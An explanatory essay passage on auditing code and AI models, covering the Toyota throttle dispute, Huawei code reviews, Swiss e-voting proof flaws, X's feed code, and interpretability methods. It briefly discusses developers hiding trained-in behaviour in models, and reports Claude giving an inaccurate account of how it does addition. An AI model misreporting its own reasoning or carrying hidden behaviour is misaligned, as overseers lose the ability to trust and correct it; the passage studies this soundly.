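In *A Case Study of Toyota Unintended Acceleration and Software Safety* (2014), Philip Koopman, the plaintiffs' other software expert, estimated how often hardware faults would occur. He assumed that Toyota built 430,000 Camrys a year and that people drove each one for an hour a day, which comes to about 157 million hours a year. At 0.2 dangerous faults per million hours, a single chip design would suffer about 31 a year across those cars. Koopman calls the numbers approximate and accepts that Toyota's safety checks would catch some of the faults.

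The jury awarded $3 million in compensation. Toyota settled before the jurors could consider punitive damages, and continued to deny that its throttle system was flawed.

### Did the defects cause the crash?

Barr admitted that no one could identify for certain which specific defects were responsible, because restarting the car deletes the evidence. Because the trial was civil, the plaintiffs only had to show that software was more likely than not the cause.

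Cummings (2017), in *Why every embedded software developer should care about the Toyota verdict*, argues that they failed to do even that. The main difficulty is where Bookout's feet were. If she was already braking when Task X stopped, she had presumably taken her foot off the accelerator, so the last value Task X wrote would have been for an idling engine. If she wasn't yet braking, pressing the brake would have alerted the monitor chip, which should have closed the throttle within a fraction of a second.

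So Barr's explanation requires something else, such as a second memory error that changed the throttle value itself. Barr compared memory errors to ricocheting bullets, which can damage several places at once. This is possible, but nobody showed that it happened in Bookout's car. The objection seems strong to me against Barr's explanation of this one crash, but it doesn't address most of his criticism of the design.

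Cummings also disputes the plaintiffs' measures of quality. Koopman had told the jury that a program should ideally have no global variables, which are values that any part of the program can change, and that Toyota's 10,000 made its code unsafe. Cummings counted 68 global variables in 8,552 lines of Koopman's own research software, which didn't have to control a car. That is 7,951 per million lines, close to Toyota's 10,000 if its code ran to a million lines, as the jury heard. But NASA's figures for the Camry are 11,253 changeable global variables in about 564,000 lines, including comments, or about 20,000 per million. That is two and a half times the density in Koopman's program.

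Barr did not persuade NHTSA. In 2015 the agency refused to investigate low-speed surging in Corollas (NHTSA, *Denial of Motor Vehicle Defect Petition*, 2015). It called Barr's theories unproven and said they concerned a different vehicle, according to *NHTSA Denies Toyota Unintended Acceleration Defect Petition*, a critical account by the advocacy firm Safety Research & Strategies. In 2016 NHTSA denied a request to make Toyota correct its throttle software (NHTSA, *Denial of Motor Vehicle Defect Petition*, 2016).

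Outsiders can do little to settle the dispute. Barr's expert report is more than 800 pages long, according to the Center for Auto Safety's *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (2013), but the public has only the slides and the testimony. Koopman and Cummings have argued at length about source code neither has seen. Both also have an interest in the matter, since Koopman testified for the plaintiffs and Cummings's company later worked for carmakers. If Toyota had published the code, engineers with no stake in the case could have checked whether the memory errors Barr described can occur.

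### A decade inside Huawei's code

Britain tried confidential inspection on a larger scale. Its telecoms companies wanted to buy equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, but the government feared that China might use it for spying or sabotage. In 2010 Huawei opened a centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, where security-cleared staff could examine its source code. Huawei owns the centre through a subsidiary, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board Annual Report* (2021). The Oversight Board, led by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), checks the centre's work and advises the government.

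The HCSEC Oversight Board's *2016 Annual Report* (2016) concluded that the centre had provided assurance that the risks to national security "have been sufficiently mitigated". Two years later, the board's *2017 Annual Report*, which covers the year to 2018, offered "only limited assurance". The inspectors had learned more about how Huawei made its software, and what they learned undermined the earlier conclusion, though the code itself had probably not become much worse.

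One problem was that the experts could not match the source code they inspected to the equipment in use. The NCSC wanted the centre to show routinely that the binary in British networks was equivalent to one built from the source code it held, according to Capacity Media's *UK security report identifies Huawei shortcomings in network systems*. This requires builds that others can repeat, which Huawei's build process made difficult. The equipment might therefore run different software from what the centre had inspected, as Commsrisk noted.

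Huawei also had poor control over code from other suppliers. Some of its products relied on an operating system that would lose its long-term support in 2020. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *2018 Annual Report*, published in 2019, the inspectors found 70 complete copies of the encryption library OpenSSL, in four different versions, and 304 partial copies in one version of the software for a mobile base station. A reviewer who approves one copy learns little about the others, and when someone discovers another OpenSSL flaw like Heartbleed, Huawei's engineers will have to find and repair every affected copy.

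Li and Soo reported in 2019 that the board did not blame the defects on interference by the Chinese state. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because a government that wants to break into a network can use an accidental vulnerability as easily as a backdoor, and badly organised code contains many such vulnerabilities.

In 2020 the board disclosed a flaw of "national significance" in equipment already in use. According to Converge Digest, it had still seen nothing to give it confidence that Huawei could complete its promised improvements. That July, although nobody had announced finding a Chinese backdoor, the government told telecoms companies to remove Huawei's equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. The immediate reason was that American sanctions would force Huawei to redesign its products around different chips, and the NCSC expected the redesigned products to be harder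 to assess.

### What outsiders found in the Swiss voting system

Swiss Post, Switzerland's national postal service, provides the best evidence that publishing source code can reveal flaws that official reviewers missed. It offered cantons an internet voting system made by the Spanish company Scytl. Official reviewers had already examined the system when Swiss Post released the source code of a new version in early 2019. About 3,200 people also registered for a public test in which they could try to break into the running system, and none managed to manipulate votes.

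Sarah Jamie Lewis, Olivier Pereira and Vanessa Teague studied the voting system's code and, in *Ceci n'est pas une preuve* (2019), described a flaw that could have let an insider change votes undetected.

The flaw was in the part of the system that protects secrecy. Before counting, several servers in turn shuffle the encrypted votes and encrypt them again, so that nobody can match a vote to a voter. A corrupt server could replace some votes during this step, so each server must supply a mathematical proof that it changed only the order and the encryption.

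To make the proof, the server has to commit to certain numbers before it knows what questions it must answer about them. It commits to a number m by choosing a random number r and publishing

g^r × h^m

where g and h are public numbers and the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime. The method is secure only if nobody knows the number x for which h = g^x. Someone who knows x can rewrite the commitment as g^(r + xm), and many combinations of r and m give the same exponent. Suppose x is 5. A commitment to m = 1 with r = 20 has the exponent 20 + 5 × 1 = 25. So does a commitment to m = 3 with r = 10. The server can wait for the question and then claim to have committed to whichever number suits it.

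With Scytl's code, outsiders could not check whether whoever generated g and h had kept x. An insider who had kept it could have replaced votes and produced a proof that passed every check. Lewis and her colleagues saw no sign that Scytl had introduced the flaw deliberately, and thought it consistent with honest programmers misunderstanding a difficult protocol. As with the two lines that someone added to Linux in 2003, nobody could tell from the code alone whether the flaw was deliberate.

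They soon found a mistake in another proof, which would have let a corrupt server turn valid votes into nonsense while appearing to decrypt them correctly. A related mistake affected the check that lets individual voters confirm their choices. The older version, which four cantons were already using, included the same check, and Swiss Post withdrew that version before the national vote in May 2019.

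These flaws were easier to recognise than most. The system had an exact specification: nobody should be able to change votes without detection. The shuffle proof came from a published paper by the cryptographers Stephanie Bayer and Jens Groth, so a specialist could check the code against the paper's mathematical assumptions. Two other researchers, Rolf Haenni and Thomas Haines, independently found the flaw in the shuffle. The 3,200 people who attacked the running system were less likely to notice it, because the server's false proofs would have looked just like true ones.

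Swiss Post then disclosed that reviewers inspecting the code privately had identified the shuffle flaw in 2017, but that Scytl had not fully corrected it. Publication led to a complete repair within weeks. This supports the claim that openness makes it harder for a maker to leave a known fault in place, which is narrower than Moglen's claim.

In June 2019 the Swiss government responded by shelving its plan to make internet voting a regular option. Swiss Post abandoned the old system, bought the rights to Scytl's code and developed a successor. It began publishing the new system's code in 2021 and offered rewards for reporting faults. New federal rules in 2022 required publication, and the Federal Chancellery took over commissioning independent reviews. It hired several of the system's critics, including Pereira and Teague, who found further problems for Swiss Post to correct. Three cantons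 began using the new system in June 2023.

### Finding faults and ruling them out

A reviewer needs only one example, which others can check, to prove that a program is faulty. To prove that it has no dangerous faults, the reviewer has to cover every input, order of events and hardware failure that matters. Barr pointed out that any combination of the Camry's 24 tasks could stop, which gives more than 16 million (2^24) combinations. Each could occur in thousands of different situations, so even his team could test only a small sample.

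Reviewers can judge the quality of a program without covering all of these cases. They can see that a safety check is inside the task it is meant to check, or that a product contains 70 copies of the same library. Such discoveries are good reasons to distrust a product, but they give only a rough idea of how many dangerous faults it contains. Koopman cites Toyota data on entertainment software that suggest one major bug for every 30 violations of coding rules. NASA's tools found 7,134 violations of a common set of rules in the Camry's engine code, which would imply about 240 major bugs. Barr checked more of the rules and found about 80,000 violations, which would imply nearly 2,700. Many of the violations were probably harmless, and the ratio may not apply to engine software.

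### What the programmers know

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur gave another reason why outsiders struggle with code. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), he argued that the most important product of programming is the programmers' understanding, which he called their theory of the program, and that source code and documentation could never fully convey it. Programmers who have this theory can explain how each part of the program relates to the outside world, why they wrote it that way, and how to change it without spoiling the design.

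He gave the example of a group that wrote a compiler and handed it to a second group, which wanted to extend it. The second group had the source code, extensive documentation and advice from the first group. Its programmers were capable, yet they repeatedly proposed patches that would have worked but destroyed the simplicity of the design. The first group saw the problem at once and could suggest simple solutions that used what was already there.

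NASA's daily meetings with Toyota's engineers were a sensible way to get some of this knowledge. The engineers could explain what a variable was for or why a check was in one place and not another, and more published code would not have replaced those explanations. But an inspector who learns a program's theory from its makers can also learn their mistakes. If Barr is right about the memory chip, NASA accepted an explanation that checking the hardware would have disproved.

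Lewis, Pereira and Teague needed much less help from Scytl's programmers, because Bayer and Groth had already written down why the shuffle proof should work and what it assumed. The people who inspected Toyota's code had no comparable document. Koopman notes that NASA did not disclose any written safety argument from Toyota. Such an argument would have explained why the throttle system was safe and given reviewers specific claims to test.

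## Which part of a neural network corresponds to source code?

Source code is useful to an inspector because it determines what the program does, people can read it, developers edit it to change the program's behavior, and anyone can rebuild the program from it. In a neural network, these properties are split among the short program that runs it, its weights, and the training data and pipeline.

| Job | Program that runs the network | Weights | Training data and pipeline |
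|---|---|---|---|
| Determines behaviour | No | Yes, together with the program | Only roughly, through training |
| People can read it | Yes | Not in the way they read code | The pipeline yes, the data only in samples |
| Developers edit it to change behaviour | Rarely | Yes, by fine-tuning | Yes |
| Others can rebuild the product from it | No | They are the product | Roughly, at great expense |

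### The program: X's recommendation code

The social network X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the code that chooses posts for users' main feeds. When it first did so, in March 2023, its owner, Elon Musk, promised that anyone interested could work out "with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users".

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, explained why they couldn't in *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023). For each post, trained models predict how likely the user is to like it, reply to it, share it and so on. The code multiplies each probability by a number X chose, adds up the results, and ranks the posts by total.

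Suppose the models predict that a user has a 10 percent chance of liking post A and a 0.1 percent chance of replying to it. For post B, the chances are 2 percent and 1 percent. In 2023 a reply counted 27 times as much as a like, so B would rank first, with a score of 0.02 + 27 × 0.01 = 0.29 against A's 0.10 + 27 × 0.001 = 0.127. If a reply counted the same as a like, A would rank first, with 0.101 against 0.03. A reader needs both the multipliers and the probabilities to predict the order, and the code contained neither. X published the multipliers separately because it changes them often. It withheld the trained models and the data, which Narayanan thought it could not release without violating its users' privacy.

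Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, examined the version that X published in 2025, which has about 615,000 lines. They started from the finished feed and traced each decision back to its source. Some traces ended at a rule they could read in full, such as the one that drops every post more than 48 hours old. Thirteen ended at something X had not released. For example, the code has 30 multipliers with a published value of 0.0, which would give every post a total of zero, and X sets the real values elsewhere. The code can also remove posts that X's language model, Grok, has labelled as spam, but it doesn't define spam, and X published neither Grok's instructions nor the model.

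When a decision moves from code into weights, reading the code no longer reveals it, as the treatment of paying subscribers shows. The 2023 code multiplied a subscriber's score by 4 for people who followed them and by 2 for people who did not. Anyone could read this rule and object to it, although Narayanan warned that doubling a score does not double the number of people who see a post. By 2025 the rule no longer ran, and the code instead passed the author's subscriber status to the ranking model, along with many other facts about the post. The model may have learned to favour subscribers, penalise them or ignore their status, and the code would be identical in all three cases.

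The published files still contained some old rules that were no longer used. Bekavac and Mayer found 36 references to settings that existed only in the 2023 version, and a less careful reader could have reported them as features of the current system.

In January 2026 X published a complete rewrite that uses a neural network based on Grok to rank posts. The developers wrote that they had "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics", according to a copy of xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026). The code is simpler as a result, but readers learn less from it. "We have the code to run the algorithm, but we don't have the model," the researcher Ruggero Lazzaroni said in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). X also left out the multipliers "for security reasons".

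X has released more since then. In May it added a small trained model so that outsiders could at least run the whole process. In August, according to *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (Hutchinson, 2026), it published code that affects how visible a post is and began testing a tool that shows users any restrictive labels on their posts. According to *What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the code, X now publishes the multipliers but not the trained weights of the live model. If that is right, a reader can now do the arithmetic for posts A and B but still cannot get the probabilities.

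### The weights

The weights determine how a network behaves. Anyone with the weights and the short program that uses them can run the model and get the same scores as the developer for the same input, apart from small rounding differences. But people can't read billions of numbers the way they read code, and researchers have had to invent special methods to learn anything from them.

Weights are more like a binary than source code in that an automatic process produced them from something else, and much of the original information is gone. Nobel and colleagues compare this to baking, since nobody can take a cake apart and confidently identify all its ingredients and how the baker combined them. For instance, a language model may use the word "delve" unusually often. One theory is that its training data contained a lot of formal Nigerian English, but they point out that outsiders with only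 the weights can do little more than guess.

Weights differ from a binary in that companies routinely adapt a model by fine-tuning its published weights, whereas hardly anyone customises a program by altering its binary. Somebody who wants a chatbot to write in a certain style may well prefer the weights to the training data, because training a model from scratch would cost far more. But fine-tuning doesn't let them redesign the network. Nobel and colleagues argue that even a brilliant engineer outside Meta could not have turned Llama 2 into a rival to Llama 3, because Meta kept the training data secret.

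### The training data and pipeline

Developers who want a substantially different model change the data or the training settings and train again, so the data and training pipeline are the closest thing to source code for editing purposes. The data usually matter more than the code that processes them. Narayanan notes that models trained on the same data with different algorithms generally behave more alike than models trained on different data with the same algorithm.

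The pipeline is ordinary software, and people can review it as such. The data are much harder to review. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need more than 300,000 years to finish a training set of ten trillion words. Computers can search it much faster, but someone has to specify what to search for. A programmer can usually work out what a line of source code does, but the effect of a training document depends on all the other documents and on the training procedure. Nobody could have predicted from a document about dumbbells that the finished network would attach arms to them. Even a small amount of bad training data can alter a model, and it can be hard to find.

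### What developers publish

Zingg and colleagues sorted well-known language models by what their developers had published as of October 2026:

| What outsiders can download | Examples |
|---|---|
| Nothing | OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini |
| Weights | Meta's Llama 4, Alibaba's Qwen 3, DeepSeek V4 |
| Weights and data | Zyphra's Zamba2 |
| Weights and pipeline | Spain's ALIA |
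| Weights, data and pipeline | Ai2's OLMo, Switzerland's Apertus 1.5, EleutherAI's Pythia |

They call the models in the last row fully transparent, but a model qualifies if its developer has published most of the data. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 qualifies, for example, although Nvidia withheld data it had no right to redistribute. Some developers publish a list of web addresses instead of the texts, and those pages can change or disappear.

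Even complete data can come from a source that outsiders can't examine. The makers of Apertus used AI-written answers in its final stage of training, and another AI model helped to score them. A model that learns from another model's output can inherit some of its traits. This resembles the problem Thompson found with compilers, because a reader can check every published answer, as they could check clean source code, without learning what the model that wrote the answers has passed on.

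People disagree about whether a model can be called open source if its training data is unpublished. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the most widely used definition of open source software, adopted a definition for AI in 2024. Users must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. To do this, they need it in "the preferred form" for making modifications, a phrase from the OSI's software definition. The OSI says that weights alone don't meet this condition. The developer must also publish the training code and a full description of the data, but has to release the data itself only where the law allows.

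By these standards, many models that companies advertise as open source are not. Nobel and colleagues compared Llama 3.2 with the OSI's older definition for software. Meta's licence excluded companies with more than 700 million monthly users and prohibited certain uses. Meta could have fixed both problems by rewriting a few clauses. The missing training data were a more serious problem, because without them nobody could make modifications that require retraining from scratch.

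The exception for data that a developer can't legally share is disputed, but there are practical reasons for it. Without it, very few large models could ever meet the definition. Training sets contain copyrighted and personal material collected from the web, and publishing one makes it easy for copyright holders to find their own work in it. Zingg and colleagues report that fear of lawsuits has already led developers to publish less, but they still consider the looser standard insufficient. They count a model's data as open only if outsiders can largely reconstruct the collection.

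The two sides want openness for different reasons. A developer who wants to build something similar may need only a detailed description of the training data, because they can gather comparable material. For assurance, the critics of the exception are right, because an inspector can't search a description for a harmful document or check whether the description is true.

### Four differences from open source software

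Advocates of fully transparent models often claim the security benefits of open source software for them. Zingg and colleagues, who work at ETH Zurich, gave four reasons why those benefits don't carry over:

- *Limited reproducibility.* Models have no equivalent of a reproducible build. To check one, outsiders would have to train it again, which is very expensive and would almost certainly produce different weights.
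- *Difficulty of patching.* Programmers can usually repair a vulnerability by changing a few lines, and users get the repair through an update. Developers have no equally reliable way to repair a model.
- *Impact of vulnerabilities.* A fault in a program mostly endangers the people who run it, so they have a reason to install the repair. Somebody who uses a model to help plan an attack endangers other people, and has every reason to keep the unrepaired version.
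- *Low interpretability.* Programmers try to write code that others can follow. No one can reliably predict a model's behaviour by examining its weights or its training data.

Their main conclusion is that users of a fully transparent model must still trust its developer to a significant degree, because reproducibility and interpretability are limited. For example, a government department might want to use such a model to sort applications for benefits, but suspect that the developer has trained it to reject certain people. The department could search the published data and find nothing wrong, but it couldn't confirm that the weights came from those data. Even if they did, it couldn't be sure that the search would have found the problem.

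This also weakens the deterrence argument, because a dishonest model developer is less likely to be caught than a software company that publishes one program and distributes another. If somebody finds harmful material in the data, the developer can say it accidentally collected something a stranger had put on the web. Schneier made the same point about carmakers disguising cheats as programming mistakes.

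Zingg and colleagues accept that transparency makes it harder for a developer to cheat. If users run a model on their own computers, its developer can't secretly replace it. They can search the training data for questions from a published benchmark, to see whether the developer trained the model on the test. They can also review the pipeline for malicious code, and repeat part of the training as an approximate check. But openness also helps attackers, who can study the weights to find inputs that defeat a model's safeguards. Zingg and colleagues think the best level of transparency depends on the user.

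Zingg and colleagues' comparison makes open source software look better than it is in one respect, because it considers what users could do with the code rather than what they are likely to do. Heartbleed went unnoticed for two years in code that anyone could have checked. In practice, most users of open source software also trust its developers. But a software user who doesn't want to rely on trust can pay experts to read the program and rebuild it, while a user of a large language model can't yet buy the equivalent at any realistic price. Zingg and colleagues say that this could change as the tools improve.

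### Why retraining gives different weights

Because computers round their results, retraining a large model tends to produce different weights, even if the developer publishes the random numbers that training started from and the exact order of the training examples. The OSI's claim that releasing the whole development process "enables complete reproducibility" is therefore too optimistic for large models.

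The standard format for precise calculations, called double precision, stores a number to 53 binary digits, or about 16 decimal ones. Just above 2^53, which is about 9 × 10^15, there are no longer enough digits to store every whole number, only the even ones. The computer therefore can't store 10^16 + 1 and rounds it to 10^16. As a result, the same three numbers can have two different sums:

(10^16 + 1) − 10^16 = 0

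(10^16 − 10^16) + 1 = 1

In ordinary arithmetic the order of an addition doesn't matter, but here it determines whether the 1 is lost. Neural networks add up long lists of products. To save time, the chips that train them split each list into pieces and add up the pieces at the same time. The order in which they combine the pieces can depend on the type of chip, the version of the software, and sometimes which piece is ready first. Training also often uses formats with far fewer digits. In one of them, bfloat16, even 256 + 1 gives 256.

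These differences are usually tiny, but training can magnify them. Consider a network with only one weight, w, and suppose that its error is (w² − 1)²/4. The error is zero when w is 1 and also when w is −1, so either value is a perfect solution. Training moves w a little way downhill at every step. The slope of the error is w³ − w, so with a step size of 0.01 the rule is

new w = w + 0.01 × (w − w³)

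When w is close to zero, w³ is negligible, so each step multiplies w by 1.01. Suppose two runs should both be at zero, but rounding has left one at 10^−16 and the other at −10^−16. After 3,000 steps they are still close, at about 0.0009 and −0.0009. After 5,000 steps one is practically at 1 and the other at −1.

In a real network, some differences shrink as training continues, and others grow like this one. With billions of weights and many steps, two runs are very unlikely to end with the same weights. The models they produce may be equally good, just as 1 and −1 are equally good in the example. So an outsider who retrains a published model and gets different weights hasn't shown that the developer lied.

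The outsider could compare the two models' behaviour instead of their weights. This would expose a developer who had published the wrong data altogether. It would be much less likely to expose deliberately hidden behaviour, because the two models might give similar answers to every question the outsider thought to ask.

### Can a developer prove how it trained a model?

Researchers have looked for other ways to show that a developer trained a model as it claims. A working method would connect the published weights to the published data, as a reproducible build connects a compiled program to its source code. It would not show that the data were harmless.

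Proof-of-learning is the method that takes the least computation. During training, the developer regularly saves the weights and records which examples were used between saves. A checker picks a few of these stretches, repeats them, and compares the results with the saved weights. Repeating 1 percent of the training takes about 1 percent of the original computation. But because of rounding differences, the checker has to accept results that are only close, so a dishonest developer may be able to invent a record that passes. Researchers first tried the method on small image-recognition networks. Zingg and colleagues consider it too fragile to rely on for networks of any size.

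A developer could in principle use a zero-knowledge proof, like those Kroll and colleagues proposed for tax audits, to prove that it had carried out every training step correctly. Users could check the proof without repeating the training. Zingg and colleagues rule out such proofs as impractical for developers because producing one takes so much extra computation.

Verifiable training removes the rounding differences, so an auditor can demand an exact match. In one version, described in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), the developer and the auditor calculate with extra digits and then round. They usually get the same rounded number, even on different chips, but values very close to halfway between two possible results can round differently. For example, if the developer's chip gives 2.4999 and the auditor's gives 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers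 gives 2 and 3. The developer therefore records which way it rounded in such cases, and the auditor rounds the same way.

The developer also publishes a hash that commits it to the weights it had at each stage. An auditor repeats the training. If the final weights differ from the developer's, the two sides compare the weights at the halfway point to see which half contains the first disagreement. By repeatedly halving the range, they can find the first disputed step out of a million in about 20 comparisons. A judge then has to examine only that step to see who is at fault, which also protects an honest developer from a false accusation.

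The researchers used this method for the complete training of an image-recognition network with 23 million weights, and for fine-tuning a language model with 117 million. According to Zingg and colleagues, others have since verified the training of models with about a billion weights, but some open-weight models have around a trillion. The main obstacle is the cost to the auditor, who has to repeat the entire training run. If that run cost $50 million, the audit will cost about the same. A government could pay for this, though a volunteer couldn't, and a single trustworthy auditor would be enough for all the model's users.

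Users can check attested training with almost no effort. The developer runs the training code under the kind of hardware attestation that Apple uses for its servers. The code adds hashes of the data it used and the weights it produced to the signed report, and anyone can compare this report with the files the developer has published. The public can do this only for a fully transparent model, because the comparison is impossible if the data or the pipeline is secret.

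So far, developers have used attested training only for small models and for fine-tuning, mainly because the protected hardware could not handle larger jobs. That limit may soon disappear, since Nvidia now builds similar protection into the graphics chips that companies use for large training runs. Users would then have to trust the chip maker and its ability to keep its signing keys secret, as they do with Apple's servers. But a chip maker has less reason than the developer to lie about what is in a particular model, so for many users this would be an improvement.

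## What can be learned from reading the weights?

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can read every number that determines its behaviour. A network with only seven numbers is small enough to show what a reader can learn from them. It has two inputs, x and y, and passes them through two units, h1 and h2:

```
h1 = max(0, x + y)
h2 = max(0, x + y - 1)
output = h1 - 2 * h2
```

The expression max(0, …) replaces a negative result with zero. When the inputs are zeros and ones, the network gives these results:

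| x | y | h1 | h2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The output is 1 when exactly one input is 1. Programmers call this function exclusive-or. A hallway light with a switch at each end works this way. The unit h1 counts how many switches are up, and h2 cancels the count when both are up.

An inspector can learn more from reading these weights than from testing the network, because the weights let them calculate the output for any input. A different network, max(0, x − y) + max(0, y − x), gives the same four answers when each input is 0 or 1. But if both inputs are 0.5, the first network outputs 1 and the second outputs 0. Tests that use only zeros and ones would miss this difference.

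Now multiply both weights into h1 by 10, and divide its output weight by 10:

```
h1 = max(0, 10x + 10y)
output = 0.1 * h1 - 2 * h2
```

Three of the seven numbers have changed, but the output is the same for every possible input. Any positive number would work as well as 10. Swapping the two units would also leave the output unchanged. So a large weight doesn't necessarily matter much, and two files with different numbers can contain the same network.

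The weights also have no names, comments or stated purpose. The file for the first version contains only 1, 1, 1, 1, −1, 1 and −2, in the order that the short program expects. Nothing in it indicates that the inputs come from light switches or should be 0 or 1. If a faulty switch sends a 3 while the other sends 0, the output is −1, and a reader can't tell from the weights whether anybody would consider that a mistake. A compiler removes the names that programmers wrote in the source code, whereas training never produces any.

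*Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, by MIRI, a research institute that studies AI risk, quotes a 1999 warning by Rodvold that inspecting a neural network's weights generally gives developers little insight into why it produced a result. MIRI also asked whether a system's size affects its transparency more than its type does. A program with 200 hand-written rules is easier to follow than most networks, but it is less obvious that anyone could follow one with 100,000 rules.

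### Easier to experiment on than a program

As well as reading the weights, an inspector can record every intermediate value, change any of them, and run the network again. In the example, forcing h2 to zero changes the output for two ones from 0 to 2 and leaves the other three outputs the same. Even someone who has never seen the formula can tell from this that h2 brings the output down to 0 when both inputs are 1.

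Programmers can do similar experiments with a debugger, but changing one byte of a program often makes it crash. A large network usually keeps working after a small change, so researchers can measure how much the change affected its answers. They can also use the calculation that training uses to adjust the weights, which estimates how sensitive an answer is to each weight, for all the weights at once.

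In 2023 Nora Belrose, then head of interpretability at the research group EleutherAI, argued that neural networks are "white boxes" because developers can read and change everything inside them. Belrose wrote that people can analyse and manipulate computer programs however they want "at essentially no cost". Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thought this was plainly wrong. He argued that somebody walking past a dumpster with a suitcase of money in it could easily take the money, but they don't know it is there. Byrnes compared a trained model to a program with a billion unlabelled parameters and no documentation, and said that interpretability researchers spend months on tiny parts of old models.

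Byrnes also asked whether an ordinary software engineer would call a one-terabyte binary a white box. Belrose answered that a binary is hard to turn into something useful, whereas anyone with a trillion weights can fine-tune them. If the original model's behavior might persist after fine-tuning, a developer could use the fine-tuned model to write examples and train a new network on those. Belrose was pessimistic about tracing a network's internal mechanisms in detail, and thought training methods were enough for "good-enough alignment", meaning the model does roughly what people want.

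Byrnes replied that how easily people can adjust a system has little to do with how easily they can understand it. They can adjust a black box that has knobs on the outside without knowing how it works inside. Anyone can understand how an old thermostat works, even if its dial is broken and they can't adjust it.

Byrnes has the better argument when the goal is assurance. A government department that suspects a model of rejecting certain benefit applicants could fine-tune it to treat everyone fairly. But the department would still not know whether its suspicion was right, or whether the fine-tuning had worked on applicants unlike those in the training examples.

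### Probes and dictionaries

The simplest way to find out what a network represents is to train a probe. To test whether a language model distinguishes true statements from false ones, for example, researchers might feed it a few thousand statements that people have labelled true or false, and record the activations (the numbers its units produce) at one layer. They then train the probe, a small classifier that is often little more than a perceptron, to predict the labels from the activations, and test it on new statements.

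A probe takes little work to train once somebody has labelled the examples, but it only finds what the researchers thought to look for. It also can't show whether the model uses the information it finds. If a medical model's activations reveal a patient's sex, researchers have to change those activations and see whether the diagnosis changes.

To find concepts that nobody thought of in advance, researchers first had to deal with a theory called superposition, which holds that a network can represent more concepts than it has units. For example, a layer with two units outputs only two numbers, but it can represent three concepts if each has its own direction:

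- A is (1, 0).
- B is (−0.5, 0.87).
- C is (−0.5, −0.87).

A later unit can detect a concept by multiplying each of the layer's two numbers by the concept's corresponding number and adding the results. If only A is present, the reading for A is 1 and the readings for B and C are −0.5, which max(0, …) turns into zeros. If all three concepts are present, their directions cancel out and the layer outputs (0, 0), the same as when none is present. The scheme works only if the concepts rarely occur together. It also makes the units hard to interpret, because each helps represent several concepts.

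A sparse dictionary is an attempt to undo this packing. Researchers record a layer's activations on a large amount of text, then train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild each set of activations from a long list of directions, using only a few at a time. If a is the list of activations, d₁, d₂ and so on are the directions, and f₁, f₂ and so on say how strongly each one is present, the training minimises

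(the squared error in a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …) + λ × (|f₁| + |f₂| + …)

The second part penalises the use of many directions at once, and a larger λ makes the description simpler but less accurate. Finally, people or language models label each direction based on the texts that activate it. Researchers call the labelled directions features. In 2023 a team at Anthropic split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features this way, including ones for Hebrew text and DNA sequences.

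The dictionary only approximates the network. One way to measure what it misses is to replace the real activations with the rebuilt ones and see how much worse the model becomes. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that doing this at a single layer usually made a model as bad as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. Researchers had reported the loss, the standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, in a way that made a large decline in ability look small.

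Plausible labels are also weak evidence, because a dictionary trained on a network with random weights can score well on some of the usual quality measures, even though the network has learned nothing.

### Tracing a circuit

A list of features doesn't explain how the model gets from a question to an answer. Anthropic (2025) described a method called circuit tracing, which first identifies features and then works out how they affect one another. It goes roughly like this:

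1. Train a dictionary that can stand in for part of each layer, so that it predicts the layer's output using features.
2. Run the model on one prompt and record which features are active.
3. Calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer.
4. Discard the weak connections, group similar features and label them.
5. Suppress or swap some features in the original model, and check that its answer changes as the diagram predicts.

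In one example, the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The diagram showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model had worked out the state as an intermediate step, which nobody could have learned from the answer alone.

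The researchers also studied how the model added 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When they asked the model how it had got the answer, it described carrying the one, as schoolchildren do. An inspector who relied on that explanation would have been misled about how the model does simple addition.

Anthropic reported that its diagrams gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it tried. Understanding the circuits for a single prompt took a few hours, even when the prompt was only tens of words long, and a successful diagram still captured only a fraction of the computation. For a smaller research model, the replacement built from features predicted the same next word as the original only about half of the time.

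Tracing individual prompts is far from inspecting a whole model. An auditor who traced 10,000 prompts at three hours each would need 30,000 hours, or 15 years of full-time work for one person. At Anthropic's success rate, they would get a satisfying explanation for about 2,500 of those prompts, and they would still have to guess how the model behaves on prompts they hadn't tried.

The method also did not explain why the model attends to some earlier words more than others. In *Tracing Feature Circuits*, nuppal (2026) tries to explain this in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, by training three kinds of replacement for parts of the model. The first reproduces which earlier words the model attends to, the second what information it copies from them, and the third the processing that follows. Each word fragment usually activates only about 10 to 20 of the features that determine where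 the model attends. But the researcher has to train replacements for every layer, and the replacements' errors can build up.

Another approach is to train a network that is easier to read. In November 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI published *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, which describes small language models trained with almost all their weights forced to zero. Each unit then has only a few connections, so there is much less to trace.

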